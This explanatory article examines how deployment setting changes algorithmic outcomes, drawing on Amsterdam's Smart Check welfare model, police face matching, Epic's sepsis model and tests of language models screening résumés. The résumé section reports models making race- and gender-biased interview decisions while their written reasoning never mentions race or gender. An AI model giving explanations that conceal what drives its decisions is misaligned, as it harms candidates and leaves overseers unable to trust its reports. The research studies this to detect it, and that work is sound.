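# How the setting of use shapes what algorithms do, and what this means for audits and legal responsibility

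## What does it mean that an algorithm's behaviour depends on its setting?

Public agencies, employers, banks and police forces use algorithms to sort people. An algorithm may score a loan application, rank a CV, match a face against a database or flag a benefit claim for review. Developers usually judge it by running it on stored past cases and counting the errors. In use, its results also depend on the cut-off officials have chosen, how staff act on the scores and how applicants adjust to both. The *model* is the computational part alone, which turns an input into a score, a label or text. The *system* is the model together with the data, settings, staff and procedures through which it affects people. The *setting of use* is the population, institution, market and instructions within which the system operates. The results for people can change when the rest of the system or its setting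 of use changes, even if the model stays the same.

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications by how much they seemed to merit an investigation, behaved differently in use than in testing. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reconstructs the case. The city trained the model on past investigations and tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, so the developers reweighted the training data, which removed most of the nationality gap in testing. In mid-2023 the city began using the reweighted model on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch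 ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and the investigators found problems at about the same rate as before. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

It is less clear why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population, so the cut-off was probably too low for live use. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not obviously explain the new bias against Dutch applicants, and Lighthouse Reports do not claim to have an explanation.

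### Three things that people call behaviour

Smart Check's "behaviour" can mean three things. It can mean the output for a fixed input: given the same 15 facts about an applicant, Smart Check returns the same score in a test as in the live pilot. It can mean the pattern of outputs across a population, such as how many applicants it flags and which groups its mistakes affect. It can also mean what happens to people once others have acted on the output, such as who has to hand over bank statements and who loses a benefit.

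Three employees handled a flagged application between the score and that outcome, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. One checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That may well be accurate for the tests before the pilot, but it describes the pilot poorly.

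### From input to outcome

Most cases fit a simple scheme. People arrive from some population, each with a set of recorded facts *x*. The model *f* turns those facts into a score *f(x)*. The system flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold *t*, and a person decides what to do about each flag. That decision then has effects in the world. When the system moves to a new setting, only *f* has to stay the same, and every other step can change.

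The setting affects an algorithm's behaviour partly through its inputs, because the people it is used on differ from place to place. American regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its shops. They noted higher false positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A language model's input also includes the instructions that an organisation writes for it.

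An algorithm's behaviour can depend on a setting in the literal sense, such as the confidence threshold a face match must reach before the software suggests it. British police use face-matching software to search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold without changing the model. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and a month later the council lowered the threshold again, still with the same model.

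An algorithm's effect also depends on the person who acts on its score. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical tool that scores defendants before trial, with a guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay under a stated figure if certain thresholds are used. The guarantee holds if judges follow the tool's recommendations. A judge who follows them only some of the time has in effect changed the threshold, and if she is more likely to depart from them in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may be meaningless.

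Finally, an algorithm's behaviour depends on how people respond to it. The American risk score COMPAS drew partly on questionnaire answers, such as how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. Selbst and colleagues point out that people who know what the answers are for have a reason to lie, and that a model built on honest answers will misjudge them if they do. When a system's outputs change the data it later receives, the result is a *feedback loop*.

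An algorithm's effects can depend on its setting even if the algorithm involves no randomness. If Smart Check had been a formula on paper, its effects would still have depended on who applied, where the city put the cut-off and what the investigators did next.

### Counting errors and selections

The usual measures are all calculated from one table. Suppose a model like Smart Check scores two groups of 1,000 applicants (the numbers are invented). In both groups, it flags 80 per cent of the applications with a real problem and 10 per cent of those without one.

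| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a problem | 100 | 400 |
| of which flagged | 80 | 320 |
| Applications in order | 900 | 600 |
| of which flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Not flagged, so no investigation | 830 | 620 |

The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the property the system tries to detect, here 10 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900 in A and 60 out of 600 in B, or 10 per cent in both. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. If the favourable outcome is not being investigated, the selection rate is 83 per cent for A and 62 per cent for B. The *disparate impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 62 over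 83, or about 0.75. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

The model has the same error rates in both groups but still sets off the alarm. In a town where both groups have a base rate of 10 per cent, the same model would produce a ratio of exactly 1.

The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real problems that the model catches and *e* the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*e*). With *d* at 80 per cent and *e* at 10 per cent, 89 per cent of flags are correct at a base rate of 50 per cent, but only 38 per cent are correct at a base rate of 7 per cent. A team that tests a model on a sample in which half the cases are real problems, then deploys it to a population of mostly blameless applicants, should expect a similar drop even if *d* and *e* stay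 the same.

In real data, error rates also differ between groups. In the figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for Amsterdam's original model, the false positive rate (the share of blameless applicants who were flagged) was 43.88 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86 per cent for Dutch ones, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people flagged, the model was wrong about 39.60 per cent of the Dutch and 33.33 per cent of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. The city chose to equalise a third measure, wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants in each group, because it reasoned that this spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is a welfare policy decision that nobody could have derived from the model.

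The false positive rate may also change with the population, although the invented table holds it fixed. Blameless applicants in one city may look different on paper from those in another. A difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it is used on is called *distribution shift*.

### Provider, deployer and auditor

More than one organisation is usually involved in developing and using an algorithm, and the EU's AI Act defines the two main roles. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In American cases, the provider tends to be called the vendor. A *deployer*, such as an employer, a bank or a city, uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Amsterdam built Smart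 Check for its own use and would be both. The same article defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", so the setting is part of the legal description of the product. The European Union did not change these definitions when it amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the legislators acknowledged in the preamble that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do.

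An *audit* is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, made so that someone can be held to account. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition. It requires auditors to be independent of the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. It also requires a concrete target, so a study of a hypothetical model does not count. The Lighthouse investigation meets both requirements, but it had limits. Data protection law kept the individual records inside the city administration, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. The city also could not reproduce its own split between training and test data.

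Definitions of an audit differ on what should be examined. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) quotes an earlier definition, in which an audit examines outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model within a system". Bandy's own review covers any socio-technical system with at least one algorithm, including the human judgement in it. Under the narrower definition, an auditor could have run the reweighted Smart Check on stored applications and correctly reported little bias by nationality.

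Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, still found little empirical work on how public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that run them.

### Five abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues argue that competent people test the model and overlook the rest because computer science teaches them early on to treat a system as a box defined by its inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that this habit is useful, but argue that it leads to five traps when applied to fairness.

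The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a fairness guarantee that leaves out the judge. The *portability trap* is the reuse of a tool designed for one social setting in another where it misleads or does harm. They illustrate it with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators sent to West Africa. The equipment failed because its designers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. An algorithm can fail in the same way when a developer takes a method for predicting good hires and applies it to defendants. An employer who wrongly shortlists a candidate loses an hour to an interview, but a court that wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous may keep them in jail, so a balance of errors that suits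 the employer can be indefensible in court. Selbst and colleagues think that even two court districts may differ too much for a tool to transfer well.

People fall into the *formalism trap* when they take a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Treating the 0.8 ratio as a complete test of discrimination is an example. Under the American legal theory of *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, but a low ratio, such as the 0.75 in the table above, isn't enough to establish that it is. The employer may answer that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the claimant may then point to an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

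The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to see that a new tool changes the institution that adopts it. For example, a risk score at sentencing measures dangerousness, and judges who see it every day may come to give less weight to rehabilitation, which it doesn't measure. Finally, the *solutionism trap* is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Amsterdam reached that conclusion after several years of development.

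The paper relies on examples, many of them hypothetical, and includes no measurements, so a city cannot use it to estimate how large the gap between test and use will be. Later field reports support its general argument. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two projects in a large public school system, one estimating children's growth from photographs and the other looking for learning risks in recordings of their reading. Both worked well enough technically, but stalled before wider use because of approvals, data access and a lack of staff to whom flagged children could be referred. In the photograph project, collecting the first data and building an early model took two months, while extending data collection to more schools took more than six further months.

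### What can be tested in isolation

Engineers can reasonably object that they routinely certify components separately, without retesting every bolt in every bridge. Some researchers want the same for machine learning. *E-LENS* (2025), for example, describes a proposed certification process adapted from the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying information technology and security software. A related dispute concerns the safety of general-purpose models. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Berkman Klein Center's summary of an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's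 *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records one argument for addressing safety in the model, which is that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so developers can deal with them most efficiently while building it.

The reply seems right, and the three senses of "behaviour" help to show which properties can be tested in isolation. Isolated testing suits properties that can be stated without mentioning a population, a threshold or a reaction. Examples are whether the score stays the same when only the applicant's name changes, whether the output ever leaves its permitted range, and whether the model can produce a given kind of text at all. An error rate on a named set of cases also qualifies, provided that the rate is always reported with that set. Fairness to applicants, the share of flags that are correct and the number of people wrongly investigated do not qualify.

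Engineers' guarantees also depend on the setting. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts for safety-relevant machine-learning components. Each contract records assumptions about the situation, such as how often the component will meet bad weather or poor light, and gives failure probabilities for each situation. If the weather changes, so does the overall risk, and anyone can repeat the calculation. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) states formally that a guarantee applies to the real world if its assumptions hold, and otherwise only to a model of the world. For a camera on a vehicle, engineers can at least list the relevant conditions. It is much harder to state and check an assumption such as "judges will follow the score equally often for all defendants".

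Certifying each component of a system, even well, does not certify the whole system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats the step from component evidence to claims about a whole system as an open scientific problem, and the teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* makes the same point about fairness. For example, a hiring process might require applicants to pass two tests, each of which would pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women on its own. If the same 50 men pass both tests but only 25 women do, the hiring process has a disparate impact ratio of 0.5, even though each test has a ratio of 1.

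Model tests can still reveal a great deal. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, evaluated the police face-matching software. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false positive identification rates as 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. Studying police procedure would not have revealed those rates, which gave the Home Office a reason to replace the model as well as argue about its settings. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it had bought a new algorithm which showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests, though police forces will still have to choose a threshold for it.

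## Why can a system pass its tests and then fail in use?

A test result describes only the cases in the test. Expecting the same result in use assumes that new cases will resemble the tested ones and that the test had the right answers. When the new cases are different, the problem is called distribution shift. The test's answers may also have been wrong or incomplete, and then the model may have passed a test of something that doesn't matter in use.

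### How new cases differ from old ones

The model uses recorded facts, *x*, to predict an outcome, *y*, such as whether a welfare application contains an error. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between *x* and *y* has changed.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of the outcome for any given input stays the same. The model is then used on more people of a kind that was rare in its training data, and its predictions for them may be poor. Inputs changed abruptly at American hospitals in the spring of 2020. Many of these hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first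 COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were correct.

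In *concept shift*, the same facts come to mean something different. A fever with fast breathing probably pointed to a virus more often in April 2020 than it had a year earlier. In welfare, a rule change can cause this shift overnight. If a city stops counting family gifts as income, a bank balance that used to suggest an error no longer does. The inputs may look the same as before, so staff can only discover this kind of shift by checking outcomes.

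In *label shift*, the proportion of people with the outcome (the base rate) changes, but people with the outcome look the same as before, and so do people without it. A model therefore tells the two groups apart as well as it did before, but a smaller share of its flags are right when true cases are rarer. The model in the earlier example catches 80 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, half of them true cases, 400 of its 450 flags are right. If only 7 per cent are true cases, it flags 56 of those 70 and 93 of the other 930, so 56 of its 149 flags are right. At 3 per cent, 24 of its 121 flags are right.

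Label shift also changes what a score means. Suppose that a model's scores are accurate probabilities in a population with base rate *b*, and that the base rate then becomes *b′*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person is a true case change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × [*b′* / (1 − *b′*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56 per cent chance of a problem when half of all applications had problems, the same score would mean a chance of about 9 per cent when only 7 per cent had problems. At that lower rate, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56 per cent chance of a problem.

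### What the labels leave out

A welfare office finds out whether people made errors only if it investigates them. A model trained on those cases learns which of the people caseworkers suspected had made errors, but nothing about errors by people nobody suspected. If caseworkers investigated one group more closely, the records will contain more of that group's errors. Testing the model on a held-back part of the same records doesn't reveal this gap, because the people who were never investigated are missing from that part too.

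Hospital records have this gap too. Studies of sepsis models often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which in practice counts a patient as a case only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that this excludes patients whose sepsis clinicians never treated. A study using this definition would count a correct alert for such a patient as a false alarm.

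A label can also be complete but measure the wrong quantity. American health systems chose patients for extra care using a commercial algorithm trained to predict each patient's costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. More data on costs could not have corrected the bias, but when the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, their measure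 of the bias fell by 84 per cent.

Later work found a similar problem with diagnoses. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, discuss models that predicted a higher risk of postpartum depression for white mothers in the United States than for mothers from ethnic minorities. They think this difference probably reflects unequal screening and treatment, since a mother who is never screened has no diagnosis for the model to learn from.

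### Smart Check from training to pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. City staff hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those investigated. They also hoped to keep people from running up debts from benefits they would later have to repay. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

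They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This built in both problems described above. The training data covered only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, and problem cases were far more common in it than among ordinary applications. The city also admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the label "investigation worthy" was a matter of opinion. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, told the city in March 2022 that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate.

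The original model flagged 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 per cent of Dutch ones. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 per cent of all Dutch ones, which accounts for the 30 per cent gap. The base rates follow from these figures and the false positive rates given earlier. The wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants were 17.68 per cent of their group and 43.88 per cent of its blameless members, so about 40 per cent of the group was blameless and 60 per cent was not. The same calculation for Dutch applicants shows that 47 per cent were not blameless. The bias figures therefore come from data in which roughly half of the applications merited investigation.

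The city then reweighted the training data to remove the link between nationality and the label. In the standard version of this method, each case gets a weight equal to the number of such cases one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In an invented example, 1,000 training cases include 300 applicants with a non-Western nationality, 180 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 700 with a Western one, 320 of them labelled investigation-worthy. Half of all cases are investigation-worthy, so one would expect 150 in the first group and 350 in the second. Each investigation-worthy case therefore gets a weight of 150/180, or 0.83, if the applicant is non-Western and 350/320, or 1.09, if Western. For the remaining cases, the weights are 1.25 for non-Western applicants and 0.92 for Western ones. The model then learns from data in which half of each group,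 by weight, is investigation-worthy. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions, though its exact formula may have differed.

In testing, the method corrected for nationality as the city wanted. The city didn't correct for anything else, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

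The city also measured whom its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The direction of the errors changed twice:

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30 per cent | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Reweighted model in testing | About equal | Men |
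| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 per cent |

Internal tests had suggested a 20 per cent gain in accuracy over caseworkers, but the live pilot did not confirm it. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model during the pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August 2023 and the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register dates to April to July.

The sources also give different dates for the end of the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts it in the autumn of 2024, but the organisation's methodology page gives late November 2023. The earlier date is almost certainly right. According to the Pulitzer Center, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. The earlier date also fits the overview's statement that the project ended nearly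 a year after the reporting began, since the reporters filed their records request in January 2023.

### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established the cause. The change in base rate surely mattered, though perhaps less than the headline figures suggest. If only 7 per cent of applications had a problem and the original model's error rates still held, about nine flags in ten would have been wrong. The pilot doesn't seem to have gone that badly, since investigators found problems about as often as they did under the old process, in which somewhat under half of investigations found one. The 7 per cent is the share of applications that caseworkers chose to flag, so the share with real problems may have been higher, or the error rates may have changed along with the base rate.

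Reweighting is another possible cause. It raises scores in the group with fewer recorded problems, here the Western applicants, and the errors in the pilot did move towards Dutch applicants. Ionescu and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in 3,000 simulated datasets, where they knew every true outcome. When a minority group had a higher rate of the condition than everyone else (13.5 against 10 per cent), reweighting made the model miss about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of that group. About three quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from worse results for that group, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The harm in medicine is being missed, but in a welfare investigation people are harmed by being flagged, so the harm would fall on the group with the lower recorded rate.

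But reweighting cannot be the whole explanation, because the same reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally in testing. The errors also shifted from men to women, even though the city had not reweighted by sex.

The people judging the flags may have changed as well. In the earlier test, experts re-examined old applications and their verdicts had no consequences, while in the pilot staff were handling live cases. If judgments became stricter or more lenient for some groups, the measured error rates would change even if the model's scores did not. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' own, which suggests that staff judgments may have affected the results, but the original model had also been trained on past investigations, and its errors were skewed in the opposite direction. Comparing the model directly with the old process might have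 helped. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

Chance may also explain the 22 per cent gap. The published accounts give no margin of error for it, and 1,600 applications is not many once they are divided by sex and outcome. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the counts would be 195 and 160, and chance would produce such a gap only about one time in thirty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing.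 He said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, which is a weaker claim than saying that it was.

### The Epic sepsis model

Smart Check ran for a few months in one city, but the Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of American hospitals, so researchers could compare it across many settings.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model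 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations, so for every 1,000 hospitalisations the model caught about 23 of 70 cases and raised about 170 false alarms.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but objected that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The first version of the model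 also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some high scores gave them no new information.

Outside studies of the sepsis model's first version reported AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At least part of that range comes from how the studies measured performance, rather than from differences between hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trace the 0.83 to a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the 0.47 to one that counted only scores from before treatment began. Without that restriction, the model scored 0.62 in the same study.

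The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to a comparison reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Would better data and local recalibration solve the problem?

One explanation for these failures is that the models were badly prepared. On this view, developers should collect better data, adjust the model to each new site and keep checking it. Epic's second version, released in 2022, is a fair test of this idea because hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

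The second version of the model is clearly better than the first. In a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues of 227,091 hospital encounters, it had a higher AUC at all four health systems (0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version). All four had tuned the model to their own data. Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at a fifth system, Mass General Brigham, and ran it without showing clinicians the scores. Their results roughly matched the vendor's own, which they think may be due to the local training.

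Even so, the four tuned models gave quite different results. The table shows these results with each model set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The sepsis rates leave out patients the study had to exclude.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold score | AUC | False positive rate | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
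| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could get badly wrong results, but local testing would reveal the problem, and staff could fix it in an afternoon. Differences in false positive rates are harder to fix. MetroHealth's alerts were more reliable than Michigan's, although base rates alone would have made them the least reliable of all, because its false positive rate was about a quarter as high. With Michigan's rate, only about 6 per cent of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Michigan's patients were more complex and stayed longer, and the model scored a typical patient there 93 times, against 11 times at MetroHealth, so it had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

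Recalibration in the strict sense can't remove such a difference. It converts each score into a more accurate probability but leaves patients in the same order, so for any given share of cases caught, the hospital gets as many false alarms as before. Retraining can change the order, and the second version suggests that it helps. It is unclear how much, because all four systems had tuned the model and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy to compare it with. After tuning, 74 to 87 per cent of alerts were still false.

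Some failures have causes outside the model. The second version's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases arose in that first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. Faster blood tests would help those patients more than further training of the model would.

A model retrained on local data also learns from local labels. Dutta and colleagues scored the same 198,494 encounters against three official definitions of sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. The definition with the highest AUC did not have the highest share of correct alerts. Retraining fits a model more closely to whichever definition the hospital picks, but the hospital still has to decide which patients it wants to find.

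If the labels are missing for some people, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Ionescu and colleagues note that a group with few recorded cases of postpartum depression may have few actual cases or may get little screening. Reweighting may partly correct the records if the cause is poor screening, but it distorts them if the difference is real. It's impossible to tell which from the records alone, so someone has to look at people the system would ordinarily ignore.

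For a welfare office, that would mean investigating a random sample of applicants whom nobody suspects. Amsterdam once had nearly complete labels because its policy until 2007 was to visit every applicant at home. Smart Check's designers were trying to spare people that sort of check.

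## How does the surrounding text or task change what a language model does?

Smart Check scored applicants on 15 recorded facts, and the Epic model uses a fixed set of hospital data. A general-purpose language model has no fixed set of inputs. It takes text, and often images, and writes a continuation. Its input *x* therefore includes the deployer's standing instructions, any documents the deployer supplies, results from tools such as web search, and the wording of the request. An employer that rewrites its instructions may change every answer the model gives.

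Nobody can test a model on every text it might be given, so a test result describes the model together with the instructions, documents and tools used in that test. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 332,044 job ads from an Indian government portal and asked them to choose between an equally qualified Mr X and Ms X. When one of these models, Llama 3.1, picked a candidate, it picked the woman 41 per cent of the time. That share fell to 11 per cent when the instructions gave the model a disagreeable personality, and rose above 95 per cent when they gave it a personality high in openness.

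The software around a model can also affect whether it refuses a request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several configurations of OpenAI's latest flagship model, all built on the same saved version. On one set of requests relevant to biological misuse, an early configuration without OpenAI's separate filters rarely refused, while the configurations with full production safeguards always did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set.

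### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Many employers would tell a screening tool the company's name and what kind of people work there. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such ordinary details matter. They took 120 real IT résumés, dropped nine very long ones, and changed the candidates' names to signal race or gender. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate, and a fair model would make the same decision whichever name was on the résumé.

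Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a short reminder of discrimination law, a longer warning about legal consequences, a direction to check for hidden assumptions, or a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. Earlier studies had found that instructions like these worked, and in simple prompts they did, with gaps in interview rates close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and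 the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

A 12-point gap is more serious when fewer candidates get through. If 60 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other receive interviews, the disparate impact ratio is 0.8, but if the rates are 20 and 8 per cent, it is 0.4.

The parts of the prompt also interacted in ways that are hard to guess. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company text and asked for a bare yes or no. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for brief reasoning first, and came back when it also included the top-10-per-cent rule. (In that last test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.) Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's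 careers page was responsible, but gaps of a similar size remained after they removed it.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in those cases either. A recruiter who read only the explanations would have missed the pattern that was clear from comparing the paired résumés.

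The prompts were still simpler than real ones. Most contained no detailed job description, and the tests compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. The commercial models are also well behind today's. But the experiment shows that a bias test on a bare prompt can be wrong about how the same model behaves when an employer uses it, even if the employer adds nothing that looks related to race or gender.

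### Changing the model instead of the prompt

An anti-bias instruction is one more piece of text among many. Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how the model represents people, whatever the text. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a series of long lists of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers ran open-weight models on invented decision scenarios and averaged the activations for, say, Black and white candidates separately. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length 1 that tracks race. They wrote *b* for the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model then judged real résumés, they replaced each activation *v* with

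*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

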